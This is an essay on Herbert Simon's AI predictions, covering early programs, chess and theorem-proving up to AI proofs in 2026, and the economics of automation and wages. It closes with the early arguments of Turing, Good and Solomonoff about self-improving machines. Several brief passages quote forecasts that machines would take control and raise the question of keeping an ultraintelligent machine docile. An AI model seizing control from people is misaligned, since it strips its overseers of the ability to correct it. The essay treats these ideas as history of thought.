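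The Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in *Principia*'s second chapter. Most of the 14 failures came when the machine ran out of time or memory. History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program* reports that it found a new and better proof of theorem 2.85 than Whitehead and Russell's. According to *The Logic Theorist and its children*, the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* rejected a paper on the results that the program's makers had written with the program listed as co-author.

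The program satisficed in the sense of Simon's 1955 paper, because it accepted any proof as satisfactory and stopped at the first one it found. It did not search for elegant proofs, so the better proof of theorem 2.85 was a lucky by-product.

Many theorems in logic turned out to be provable by computer without heuristics. By 1960 the logician Hao Wang had written a program that used a systematic procedure for the same kind of logic. It proved more than 200 of *Principia*'s theorems in under three minutes of computing, not counting input and printing. In *Artificial intelligence* (1995), Simon accepted that what he called "brute force disciplined by mathematics" works well on problems with a regular structure. He argued that people use heuristics to cope with problems that lack such a structure, without any guarantee of finding the best solution, or any solution.

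### The General Problem Solver

Everything in the Logic Theorist was specific to logic. In 1957 its makers began the General Problem Solver, or GPS, which kept its method separate from the information about any particular problem. GPS used means-ends analysis, in which it compared the current state with the goal, picked out a difference, and applied a rule to reduce it.

One of its exercises was to turn R ∧ (¬P → Q) into (Q ∨ P) ∧ R, where ∧ means "and".

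| Expression | Difference from the goal | Rule that reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| R ∧ (¬P → Q) | R is on the wrong side | swap the two sides of an "and" |
| (¬P → Q) ∧ R | P and Q are in the wrong order | replace x → y with ¬y → ¬x |
| (¬Q → P) ∧ R | "implies" stands where the goal has "or" | replace x → y with ¬x ∨ y |
| (Q ∨ P) ∧ R | none | |

If GPS could not apply a useful rule straight away, making the rule applicable became a new goal. Newell and Simon compared this to a father taking his son to nursery school. The difference he has to reduce is distance, and a car can do that. But the car won't start, so he needs a battery, and he has to go to a garage to get one.

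GPS also solved puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. It was less general than its name suggested, because for each new kind of problem a person had to write down the objects, the rules and a table of which rules reduced which differences. This preparation often included much of the thinking needed to solve the problem.

Bacon, a later program from Simon's group, searched for scientific laws in data. If two quantities rose together, it computed their ratio, and if one rose while the other fell, it computed their product. These heuristics can be tried on the planets, with D for a planet's distance from the sun (the Earth's is 1) and P for the length of its year in Earth years.

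| | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Jupiter | 5.20 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

A planet's distance from the Sun (D) and its orbital period (P) rise together, so the program, Bacon, computes D/P. That ratio falls as D rises, so Bacon multiplies the two and gets D²/P. This rises as D/P falls, so Bacon multiplies those two and gets D³/P², which is the same for every planet. Bacon has thus reached Kepler's third law on its third attempt. Simon said this took about 59 seconds, as Staples reported in *Computer intelligence* (1983). Kepler's job was harder because he was not given the two relevant columns of numbers.

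Faster computers helped all of these programs, but each one depended on choosing well what to try next. Simon expected that machines would soon get past human limits by choosing well in this way.

### The forecasts of 1957 and 1965

In November 1957 Simon gave an address, written with Newell, to the Operations Research Society of America (the economics blog Conversable Economist reprints long extracts). Operations research applies mathematics to practical decisions such as how much stock to hold. Simon said its existing methods suited "well-structured" problems, which people can state in numbers and solve by a known, feasible calculation. Most of an executive's decisions don't fit that description, because the important factors may be expressed in words, as in drafting a sick-leave policy, or the goal may be vague, or nobody may know a workable procedure. Simon announced that computers had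 begun to solve such problems, and that in a "visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind.

He made four predictions for the following ten years:

1. A computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it.
2. A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
3. A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
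4. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about such programs.

Simon warned his audience that there were still very few successful heuristic programs, but he cited one that played "a pretty fair game of checkers" and a computer at the University of Illinois that composed music.

In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do, and argued that automation would not cause lasting unemployment. In 1983, two years before that deadline, he told a business audience in New York that he saw "no discernible limits" to what people could program computers to do. Staples's report of the talk gives no new date for the prediction. Mathematicians had already proved that no program can solve every case of certain problems, but Simon was comparing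 computers with people, who have no general method for those problems either.

### Hubert Dreyfus's objection

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the forecasts in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), which he wrote for RAND, and at greater length in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He thought early programs had succeeded because their problems were small, and that their makers were wrong to expect steady progress from there. Larger problems have vastly more possibilities. A good chess player handles them by seeing which part of the board matters before counting out moves, not by searching faster.

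Dreyfus argued that no list of rules could reproduce this. A program that uses a rule to pick out the relevant facts needs another rule for when to apply the first, and so on without end. Conlisk's chooser faces a similar regress in deciding how long to spend deciding. Dreyfus thought people escape the regress because they are already in a situation, with bodies and concerns of their own, and some things stand out to them.

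The best-known reply to Dreyfus came in 1967, when he lost a game of chess to Mac Hack, a program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT. The loss proved little, since Dreyfus was an amateur and had been describing the weaker programs of a few years earlier.

Simon's better answer was that intuition is recognition. In 1973 he and William Chase showed people chess positions for five seconds and asked them to rebuild them from memory. With positions from real games, a master put back about 16 pieces and a beginner about 4. With pieces scattered at random, the master did hardly any better than the beginner. The master's advantage therefore came from knowing thousands of patterns, which a machine could in principle store too.

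Dreyfus was right that the timetable was much too short, and probably right that writing down rules would never achieve what Simon predicted. The programs that later did best were neural networks, which learn patterns from examples by adjusting millions of numbers, without programmers writing the patterns down. That fits Simon's account of intuition better than it fits his early programs, and it counts against any claim that the skill Dreyfus described is beyond a digital computer. In 1988 Dreyfus and his brother Stuart acknowledged that neural networks might escape part of the objection.

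### Chess

Newell, Shaw and Simon returned to chess in 1957 and wrote a program that imitated human players. Laird and Rosenbloom judged that it never did remarkably well. Newell had noticed that only four or five thousand different legal moves can arise in the whole game, and about twenty years later this observation led to the hardware of HiTech, a chess machine that tested all of those moves in parallel at each step. By 1983, according to Simon, the most powerful programs examined half a million to a million possibilities before each move. A person studying a difficult position for 15 or 20 minutes probably examined no more than 100, and a grandmaster differed from an amateur by examining the right ones.

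IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. The figures below for Deep Blue come from its designers. Those for the AI company DeepMind's program AlphaZero and for Stockfish, a leading conventional program, come from DeepMind's 2018 report on matches between the two.

| | Positions per second | Positions in three minutes |
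|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, 1997 | about 126 million | 23 billion |
| Stockfish, 2018 | about 60 million | 11 billion |
| AlphaZero, 2018 | about 60,000 | 11 million |

AlphaZero examined a thousandth as many positions as Stockfish, yet in 1,000 games it won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It used a neural network to evaluate each position and to choose which moves to examine further. So the 1957 prediction came true through far more calculation than Simon had in mind, and the kind of selective search he favoured proved stronger about twenty years later.

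But AlphaZero's selectivity required a lot of computation. Its network used far more arithmetic to evaluate a position than Stockfish did then, and it had learned from 44 million games against itself. Even with this selectivity, AlphaZero considered something like 100,000 times as many possibilities during play as a person does. Stockfish's developers added a small, fast neural network in 2020 and kept the rapid search, and the combination has been at or near the top of computer chess ever since.

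### Theorems

The Logic Theorist had found a new proof of an old theorem, which falls short of the second prediction. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map, but they devised the argument and the machine checked cases. A better candidate is the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s, which William McCune's program EQP proved in 1996. People can argue about whether that theorem was important, but the results of 2026 undoubtedly are.

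In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. In August it published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026), and on 6 October it released hundreds more results. *The Mathocalypse* (2026), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, puts their number at 372. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, a result took on average about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

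One of the October results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture concerns a puzzle in which every point of a network must get one of k colours, and every link allows exactly one colour at one end for each colour at the other. If some colouring satisfies every link, it is easy to find, because guessing one point's colour determines the colours of all the points connected to it. Subhash Khot conjectured in 2002 that the problem becomes hard when even the best colouring may leave a few links unsatisfied. For any small fraction ε, given enough colours, it is NP-hard to tell a puzzle in which some colouring satisfies at least 1 − ε of the links from one in which no colouring satisfies more than ε. NP-hard means at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method.

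As Aaronson explains, it follows that for many optimisation problems, finding even a slightly better approximation than the standard one is NP-hard. A satisficer who sets her standard a little too high on these problems therefore faces an NP-hard task, as does someone who wants the best answer.

Human experts had been working on the conjecture for years. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) describes three who rushed out a milestone result of their own when they heard rumours of the AI proof. Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had spent much of her career on the problem, found that the AI proof uses "a completely new bizarre code", which makes it hard to dismiss as a rearrangement of earlier attempts.

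The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns how prime numbers are distributed among the whole numbers. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and a standard formula misses that figure by about 38,000. The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that the formula's error at a number x never grows much faster than the square root of x. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line," he wrote in a statement that McBurnett quotes in *After the heroes* (2026).

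The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), posted the next day, certifies it as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two separate tools confirmed that it proves the hypothesis itself, not a similar statement, and several independently written checkers accepted it. One checker took under 28 minutes, according to Andrew Sutherland's log in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), while a person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to read the proof.

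These machines satisfice too. Lean accepts or rejects a proof regardless of its clarity, like the chooser in Simon's 1955 model who scores every outcome 1 or 0. Cutts reports in *AI is turning math into a science* (2026) that Alpöge had a written 250,000-page draft but considered it "slop" and didn't publish it. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, whom McBurnett also quotes, said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". No computer could have reached such a proof by the British Museum algorithm. The model must have been very good at choosing what to try, as Simon expected, although training it to do so takes an enormous amount of calculation.

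In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Kit Yates concludes that AI has overtaken people in arguably the hardest kind of mental work. That is a fair reading when the work is finding proofs. But Simon considered a problem ill-structured when it involved symbols, lacked a workable procedure and had a vague goal. An open conjecture has the first two features, but its goal is exact. Success in mathematics is therefore weaker evidence about decisions where people disagree over what counts as a good result.

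Simon's second prediction came true 29 years late if the Robbins conjecture counts, and 59 years late if it doesn't. Later forecasters instead predicted too late a date. According to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a week before Alpöge's announcement they still expected the Riemann hypothesis to be proved in 2035.

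### Music and psychology

The third prediction is harder to date because it depends on critics. The Illinois computer's string quartet of 1957 was a curiosity, and no computer had won over the critics by 1967. In 1997, an audience at the University of Oregon heard three pieces, one by Bach and two in his style, by a music professor and by David Cope's program EMI. Most listeners took the program's piece for the real Bach. In a 2025 survey of 9,000 people for the streaming service Deezer, 97 per cent could not reliably tell fully AI-generated songs from human ones. The prediction was too early, and critics can still dispute whether it has come true, because music can pass for human without having "considerable aesthetic value".

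The fourth prediction was wrong in substance. Newell spent his last years on Soar, a program meant to be a single theory of the whole mind, and some psychologists do write their theories as programs. Many more borrowed terms from computing, such as storage, retrieval and processing. But most psychological theories remain verbal or statistical. Faster computers did not change that, because the prediction depended on what psychologists would find useful.

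### Any work a person can do

The 1965 forecast had a deadline of 1985 and has still not come true. By 1983 Simon partly understood why. He told his New York audience that it had proved much easier to automate a college professor than a bulldozer operator, and that people had somewhat oversold robots for the short run. Factories had mechanised by adapting the surroundings to the machine, even smoothing the floor it rolled on. To cope with an ordinary room, robots would need to recognise what was in it and have hands that could pick up an egg without breaking it.

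## Simon's argument that automation would not displace workers, and its critics since 1966

Simon believed that machines could do any work a person can do, but that people would keep their jobs. The sociologist Daniel Bell, who sat on a national commission on automation, recommended Simon's book *The Shape of Automation* in a letter to The New York Review of Books in November 1965. Bell wrote that Simon called himself a technological radical and an economic conservative. Simon had two arguments for holding both positions, one about who does which task and the other about wages.

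### Bookkeepers and stenographers

The argument about tasks comes from a 1960 paper, "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?", which Langlois (2002) quotes at length in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*. Simon already expected machines to be able to do any job in an organisation, but he added that this "says nothing of how we shall use them".

How people use machines depends on comparative advantage, a principle that the economist David Ricardo applied to trade between countries. Each party should do the work at which it is relatively better, even if one of them is better at everything. Simon imagined computers that were 1,000 times as fast as bookkeepers at arithmetic but only 100 times as fast as stenographers at taking dictation. An hour of computer time could then replace 1,000 hours of bookkeeping or 100 hours of dictation, so an office with limited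 computer time should use it for bookkeeping and leave dictation to people, even though the computer is faster at both. Simon expected such an office to employ fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers.

Simon thought people's greatest advantages over machines were flexible problem-solving, the use of their senses and hands, and the ability to walk over rough ground. He expected the eyes, hands and legs to be the hardest to replace. Langlois judged in 2002 that the paper's predictions had held up remarkably well. Langlois expected people to crowd into jobs that need judgement, perception or movement, partly because it would remain economical to build machines that did one narrow thing well. General-purpose language models are evidence against that last point, since the same model can keep accounts, take dictation and advise on a staff grievance.

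Comparative advantage guarantees the stenographer useful work but not a living wage. An hour of her dictation saves a hundredth of an hour of computer time, which is worth $10 to the office if computer time costs $1,000 an hour and $1 if it costs $100. No office will pay her more than she saves it. She could therefore have a comparative advantage in dictation and still earn too little to live on, which for her would amount to displacement. So Simon also needed an argument about wages.

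### The wage equation

He gave one in *The Shape of Automation*, and the economics blog Digitopoly sets it out. The economy makes a single good, which people can either consume or save and use as capital. Making one unit of it takes a units of labour and b units of capital. The wage is w and the interest rate is r, so a producer who uses a unit of capital has to pay 1 + r for it. Competition removes any further profit, and the costs of a unit add up to its price, which is 1:

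wa + (1 + r)b = 1.

Rearranged to give the wage, this is

w = (1 − (1 + r)b) / a.

Suppose a and b are both 0.5 and interest is 10 per cent. Capital then costs 1.1 × 0.5 = 0.55 per unit of output. That leaves 0.45 for half a unit of labour, so the wage is 0.9. The table compares this with some new techniques.

| Technique | a | b | r | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10% | 0.90 |
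| Needs less labour | 0.4 | 0.5 | 10% | 1.125 |
| Needs less capital | 0.5 | 0.4 | 10% | 1.12 |
| Needs much less labour and more capital | 0.2 | 0.7 | 10% | 1.15 |
| The same, with scarce capital | 0.2 | 0.7 | 20% | 0.80 |

Simon argued that as long as interest stays at 10 per cent, "an advance in technology can only produce a rising level of real wages", even if the advance saves labour. Owners earn the same return on each unit of capital as before, so the whole gain goes to the workers.

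The labour needed to make a product can fall greatly. Langlois describes Adam Smith's pin workshop, where ten men made about 48,000 pins a day, and a 1980 factory where one person minding 24 machines made about 6 million a day, roughly 1,200 times as many per worker.

In the table's fourth row, workers' share of output falls from 45 per cent to 23 per cent while their wage rises by more than a quarter. A falling share is therefore poor evidence that workers are getting poorer. Autor and Kausik (2026) make this case with data from twelve industrialised countries. They show that wages in a competitive economy are highest at a particular labour share, and they estimate that all twelve countries are still above it. Further automation should therefore raise wages until a country reaches that share, and lower them if the share falls further.

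The last row shows the exception Simon allowed for. The new technique uses 3.5 units of capital per worker where the old one used 1. If people don't save more, firms bid against one another for the available capital and interest rises. In this example it stops rising at 20 per cent, because at that rate both techniques pay a wage of 0.8 and no firm gains by switching. Workers then earn less than they did before the new technique, as they do whenever interest settles above about 17 per cent. Simon thought this was the only way technical progress could lower real wages. But a high return encourages people to save, and as capital accumulates, interest can fall back towards 10 per cent and the wage can rise towards 1.15.

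The equation takes the amount of labour as given and lets the wage adjust, so it can't show that everyone who wants a job will find one. Bell relied on demand to make that case. He wrote that automation means fewer employees per unit of output, but that total employment depends on how much people and governments buy. He cited a survey of ten federal agencies where new data-processing machines affected 1,325,000 employees. Over three years the machines displaced 1,600 of them, and only 2 per cent of those, about 32 people, lost their jobs. Bell attributed this to steady demand for government staff, so the survey was a weak test of what happens when demand falls.

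### Machines that need no workers

Every technique in the table uses some labour. Suppose instead that a machine requiring m units of capital can do everything a worker does. An employer can hire a person for w or use the machine for (1 + r)m, so the wage can't stay above (1 + r)m. At 10 per cent interest and a wage of 0.9, employers would buy the machine only if m were below about 0.82.

Now let m fall to 0.6. The original technique used half a unit of labour, which a machine can supply for 0.3 units of capital. Adding the 0.5 units of other capital, producers can make one unit of output from 0.8 units of capital and no people at all. Anyone with 0.8 units can turn them into 1, a return of 25 per cent, so nobody will lend at 10 per cent any more. With interest at 25 per cent, the wage under the original technique is

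(1 − 1.25 × 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.75,

which is exactly what the machine costs, 1.25 × 0.6.

Extra saving does not help here as it did when capital was scarce. Savers can always put another 0.8 units into production without workers and earn 25 per cent, so interest doesn't fall however much they save. Output grows with the number of machines while the wage stays at 0.75. Simon's condition that interest remains constant fails because the machines can produce without workers.

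If m falls again, to 0.3, the wage drops to 0.46. But if m stays at 0.6 and the other capital needed per unit of output falls from 0.5 to 0.25, the wage is 1.09, above the original 0.9. Workers whom machines can fully replace may therefore still gain if the rest of production gets cheaper fast enough.

### What happened to the horse

Simon knew that machines had fully replaced horses as workers. Gray (1970), in a hostile review of Simon's book for the *Michigan Daily*, repeats its figures of 21 million horses in the United States in 1915 and 2 million by 1960. According to Digitopoly, Simon answered that the number of horses depended on the market, so when demand fell, the supply soon fell too. That doesn't have to happen with people, whose numbers don't depend on what employers will pay for them.

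This is a good reason to expect that people would still be there after their work lost value, but a poor reason to expect that they would live well. A horse was no longer worth keeping once a tractor could do its work for less than the price of its oats. In the example above, a wage of 0.75 supports a person who can live on 0.5 but not one who needs 0.8. The rest of Simon's answer has to come from the wage equation, which depends on the condition on interest.

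In December 1966 a reviewer for The New York Review of Books used the example of the horse to criticize Bell's commission, which had just reported that high enough demand would prevent lasting technological unemployment. The reviewer imagined a horse commission in 1907 whose staff found that the number of horses had risen for as long as anyone could remember and that each horse was eating more oats. They might have recommended a policy for keeping a growing herd fully employed. As tractors arrived, output per horse would have soared because farms were producing more with fewer horses.

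The reviewer also pointed out that a horse that owned stocks and bonds would have continued to prosper after draft animals were no longer needed, and that horses could not vote. What happened to horses could in principle happen to people, but a democracy would not allow it. On this view, the outcome depends on who owns the machines and whether everyone else has enough political power to claim a share.

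Simon agreed that a society which benefits from a change should "compensate generously those who would otherwise be harmed by it". Gray, a graduate student who described himself as a "revolutionary-at-large", quoted this rule but thought it was moralising, and asked about the former coal miners of Appalachia. The complaint has some force, since neither of Simon's economic arguments explains why the winners would pay.

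### The exchange with Robert Heilbroner

*Automation Anxiety* (Akst, 2013) quotes the passage that started the quarrel, from the economist Robert Heilbroner's March 1966 review of Simon's book. Simon had forecast an average family income of $28,000 soon after 2000, in 1966 dollars. Heilbroner carried the trend forward to $56,000 by 2025 and $112,000 by 2045. (At the 3 per cent annual growth he assumed, income would take about 23 years to double, not 20.) Long before then, he thought, people would run out of things they wanted to buy, "unless the economy is to become a collective vomitorium". If demand stopped growing while machines kept raising output per worker, there would be less and less work to do.

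Simon replied in The New York Review of Books that May. He agreed that machines had driven workers out of farming and manufacturing, but argued that they had not driven them out of the labour market, since unemployment was below 4 per cent and falling after half a century of rapid technical progress. He concluded that "economic institutions, not technology" set the level of employment. He also wrote that he had great respect for people's ability, "given a little advance warning", to find ways of spending $112,000 without vomiting. In his view, worrying about automation took attention away from population, poverty, the bomb and "our own neuroses", which needed it more.

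He continued the joke in Dissent's *The Automation Bogy*, observing that people without jobs could hardly afford to eat until they vomited. That is a fair point against anyone who predicts both glut and poverty for the same people. But a society can have both if the glut goes to the owners of the machines while everyone else is poor.

Heilbroner's answer, printed in the same issue of The New York Review of Books as Simon's letter, depended much less on the ceiling, which he now expected in 50 to 75 years. He asked where displaced workers would go next. Those who left farms and factories had found jobs in services because demand there was growing and machines had been slow to enter that work. He assumed that machines were now about to enter it. He admitted that workers might move on to yet other services, but he guessed that they wouldn't and that society would have to turn to public jobs,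 shorter hours or earlier retirement.

Simon turned out to be right about jobs for the next sixty years. The number of Americans in work has more than doubled since 1966, from about 73 million to over 160 million. Heilbroner's ceiling on demand was due between 2016 and 2041, but there is no sign of it so far. Akst remarks that the thinkers of the 1960s had no idea how much Americans would one day spend on health care, higher education and pets.

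Simon was badly wrong about incomes. His forecast of the average for 2006 was more than $200,000 in 2013 dollars, by Akst's conversion, and the actual figure was less than half of that. His equation also used a single wage, which hid large differences between workers. Akst cites research by Michael Greenstone and Adam Looney, who found that the median earnings of American men aged 25 to 64 fell by 28 per cent after inflation between 1969 and 2009. For men who had not finished high school, the fall was 66 per cent. Many former factory workers had stopped working altogether. Akst attributes these losses only partly to technology, and also cites trade and the arrival of more women and immigrants in the labour force.

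In a 1965 essay, Heilbroner correctly predicted that machines would next take on the office worker's skills of "sorting, filing, checking, calculating", and computers did take over much of that work. But he was wrong about how soon people would run out of other services to move into. In his letter, Simon did not say what they would do if machines could do the new jobs too.

### Economists return to the question

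More than fifty years later, Caselli and Manning (2019), in *Robot Arithmetic*, proved a more general version of Simon's result without knowing of his work. Their model has several goods and several types of worker. According to slides in the Bank of England's *The Labour Market Impact*, they found that new technology can't make every type of worker worse off, but it might benefit only a small group. The average wage rises if machines and other investment goods become cheaper relative to consumer goods, and Caselli and Manning say the data support this condition.

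They assumed perfect competition, a constant interest rate and constant returns to scale, which means that doubling all the inputs doubles the output. They compared economies in a steady state. If a machine replaces workers completely and returns 25 per cent, as in the earlier example, no steady state exists with interest at 10 per cent, so the theorem doesn't cover that case.

The economist Benjamin Moll commented under the Digitopoly post that he, Lukasz Rachel and Pascual Restrepo could overturn the result by changing one assumption. They assumed that people save more only if they get a higher return, so a new technique that needs a lot of capital permanently raises interest rates. In the table's example, if people would supply the extra capital only at 15 per cent, the wage would rise from 0.9 to 0.975 instead of 1.15, and at 18 per cent it would fall. They published the argument as *Uneven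 Growth* in 2022, concluding that automation can leave wages stagnant while raising the incomes of people who own wealth.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, considers the extreme case of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as knowing how to do every kind of work with a finite amount of computation. He assumes that "compute", the computations an economy's machines can perform, grows without limit.

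Restrepo divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Bottleneck work, such as growing food or producing energy, is essential to growth because its price rises without limit if it doesn't expand. Supplementary work can stay the same size while the economy grows. His possible examples include crafts, hospitality and academic economics.

He shows that machines eventually take part in all bottleneck work, which seems to contradict comparative advantage. Suppose people kept one bottleneck task to themselves. Machines would produce more and more of everything else while the output of that task stayed the same, holding back the whole economy. Eventually it would be worth using machines for that task too. The same would happen in Simon's office if it kept buying computers. Once they could do the bookkeeping with time to spare, the office would also use them for dictation alongside the stenographers,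 and each stenographer would earn the value of the computer time her work saved.

When every kind of work is a bottleneck, Restrepo's economy ends up with a simple formula:

output = A × (machine compute + the compute it would take to replace everyone's work).

A person's wage is the compute needed to replace that person times the output that one more unit of compute produces. The formula measures human work in units of compute and adds it to machine compute, so growth no longer needs more human work. Once machine compute is 99 times what it would take to replace everybody, workers receive 1 per cent of output, and their share tends to zero as compute grows. People in supplementary jobs that firms have not automated earn less than it would cost to replace them, since otherwise firms would automate those jobs too.

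Restrepo nevertheless argues that total wages will be at least as high as before AGI. If they weren't, a group of workers could set up a zone without AGI, produce as people used to, and earn the old wage. The argument holds if compute and human skill are the only scarce things. If the workers in the zone also need land, or capital that machines can use elsewhere, they have to outbid the AGI economy for it. This happened in the example with the all-purpose machine, where the wage fell from 0.9 to 0.75 because anyone who kept the old technique had to pay 25 per cent for capital. Restrepo acknowledges the exception but expects AGI to help expand the supply of land and energy too. Even if total wages rise, most workers can still earn less.

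Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), commenting on the chapter in *Discussion*, are much less sure that workers would gain. They note that Restrepo compares full automation with none, whereas the real starting point is an economy that has already automated a good deal. Wages have historically fallen when machines took over the most expert part of a job. The three also doubt that workers would still be paid what they add to output if the owners of AI companies became rich enough to dominate politics, a concern about loss of control as well as income.

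The effect on wages also depends on the route to AGI. If compute is scarce, Restrepo expects firms to automate a job only when it becomes worth the compute, so workers have time to move and wages change smoothly. If compute is plentiful and firms are waiting for better algorithms, the change is sudden. Workers who do the last task machines can't do may earn a large premium, then lose it as soon as a program can do it. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) describes a similar fall for the whole economy. In its model, wages can rise forever if people always have harder tasks to move to, but they collapse if those tasks run out.

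### Work that might stay with people

Several economists think the tasks will not run out soon. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) starts from the observation that seeing, walking and handling things often take a machine far more computation than mathematics does. Because physical work takes so much computation to automate, people can go on doing it for a long time and keep a positive share of income. They will keep that share permanently only if machines can never do some physical task, however much compute they use, or if compute stops growing. This argument is close to what Simon said in 1960 about eyes, hands and legs, and it has the same weakness, because it relies on the present cost of robots.

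Cost can hold automation back even where the technology exists. Thompson and colleagues cite a study of tasks that computer vision can already do. It estimated that employing people for these tasks would remain worthwhile for decades, even if the cost of automating them halved every year. Such cases fit Simon's remark that we can learn nothing about how we will use machines from what they can do.

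*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) replies to Restrepo that checking is the real bottleneck. If companies run more AI agents than people can supervise, some of the apparent output will be worthless or harmful, and growth will depend on the cost of human verification. That could keep people in demand as inspectors, but only for as long as machines can't do the inspecting. In mathematics, software such as Lean already checks formal proofs. Human inspectors have a better chance in work with no exact standard of success, such as settling a grievance or designing a school.

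### Employment in 2026

Economists have begun to look for the effects of AI in employment records, mainly by comparing "exposed" jobs, whose tasks AI can do, with jobs whose tasks it mostly can't. In 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from ADP, a large American payroll company, and found that since late 2022 the employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13 per cent relative to others, even after accounting for shocks that affected a whole firm at once. In August 2026 the same three economists reported, in a paper whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement", that employment of people this age in the most exposed jobs was 19 per cent below that of their peers.

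The Banque de France reported a similar pattern in October. Since late 2022, French employers had cut permanent hiring of young people more in exposed occupations than in others, but total employment had not discernibly fallen. Employers who need less labour can stop recruiting without dismissing anyone, so it makes sense that people looking for a first job would be affected first.

A Statistics Canada study, reported in the press in November, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Young Canadians were also getting fewer jobs in occupations with little exposure to AI, so something other than AI must explain at least that part of the decline. A similar cause might explain some of the gap in other countries, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, given the French and American comparisons between exposed and unexposed jobs.

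From Simon's example of bookkeepers and stenographers, one would expect fewer openings in some occupations but a steady total. The early part of Restrepo's sudden transition would look much the same, with a few groups losing out while everyone else carried on. Pay would be a better way to distinguish the two accounts. If Simon was right, workers who leave automated jobs should find wages rising elsewhere. In Restrepo's model, if machines can fully replace their skills, their pay will fall to the cost of the compute that does the same work.

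## The argument from self-improving machines to the singularity, 1951 to 2010

Restrepo and other economists ask what would happen to wages if machines could do every kind of work. According to an older argument, such machines would soon surpass human ability, because designing machines is one kind of work they could do.

### Turing and Good

Alan Turing's *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951) was a talk for The '51 Society, a BBC radio discussion programme made in Manchester. Turing, the mathematician who had laid the foundations of computer science, thought that once machines could think, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should expect them to take control at some stage, though he gave no date. He argued that machines could learn, would not die, and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another.

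The idea of machines designing better machines came from I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codes. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas, Muehlhauser (2012) finds it in a 1959 paper by Good. Good gave a fuller version in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He thought the main difficulty was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, engineers could probably build one with that of a human baby, and a "further small percentage increase in cost" would get them a baby Newton. They would educate it, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and much cheaper machine. Science would then advance far faster than it ever had. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978.

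Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". A speaker on British television had said there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a person, because people already had an easier way of making brains. Good replied that if engineers could build a machine with human intelligence, they could probably make it ultraintelligent for twice the money. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the century. He wrote that it would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

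Good's reasoning works well for one step. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, and it is better at design than they are, it can design a machine better than itself. But Good compared the machine with any single person, whereas its designers would probably be thousands of people with a lot of shared knowledge. He also didn't estimate how much better each new machine would be than the last.

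Good expected even an ultraintelligent machine to have limits. He accepted the rule of maximising expected utility, but wrote that a rational chooser must also allow for the cost of handling information, including theorising. He thought this was why people remember what a sentence meant and forget its wording. If people could word each idea in 100 ways and their brains stored every wording separately, linking two ideas would take 10,000 connections instead of one. Good expected the machine to need to economise in the same way, so it would be boundedly rational in Simon's sense, though with much wider bounds than people have.

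### Solomonoff's equations

Ray Solomonoff attended the 1956 Dartmouth meeting that launched AI as a field. His paper *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) listed milestones on the way to a machine many times as capable as the whole community of computer scientists. One milestone was a program that could usefully work on improving itself. Solomonoff noted that Newell and Simon had tried and failed to get their General Problem Solver to improve its own methods. A later program, Douglas Lenat's Eurisko, did well in several fields but could not find good heuristics for its own use.

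Solomonoff expected growth to take off once a machine matched a human scientist. Training the first one would be expensive, but its owners could copy its memory into a second for little more than the price of the hardware. That price was halving about every four years, and he assumed that more computer scientists, human or artificial, would make it fall faster. He put this into two equations:

dc/dt = R × x

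d(ln x)/dt = A × c

Here c is the size of the community, x is the computing power a dollar buys, and both start at 1. R is the rate of spending on artificial scientists. Solomonoff set A at 0.173, so that the price of computing halves every four years if the community doesn't grow. Combining the equations gives

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R.

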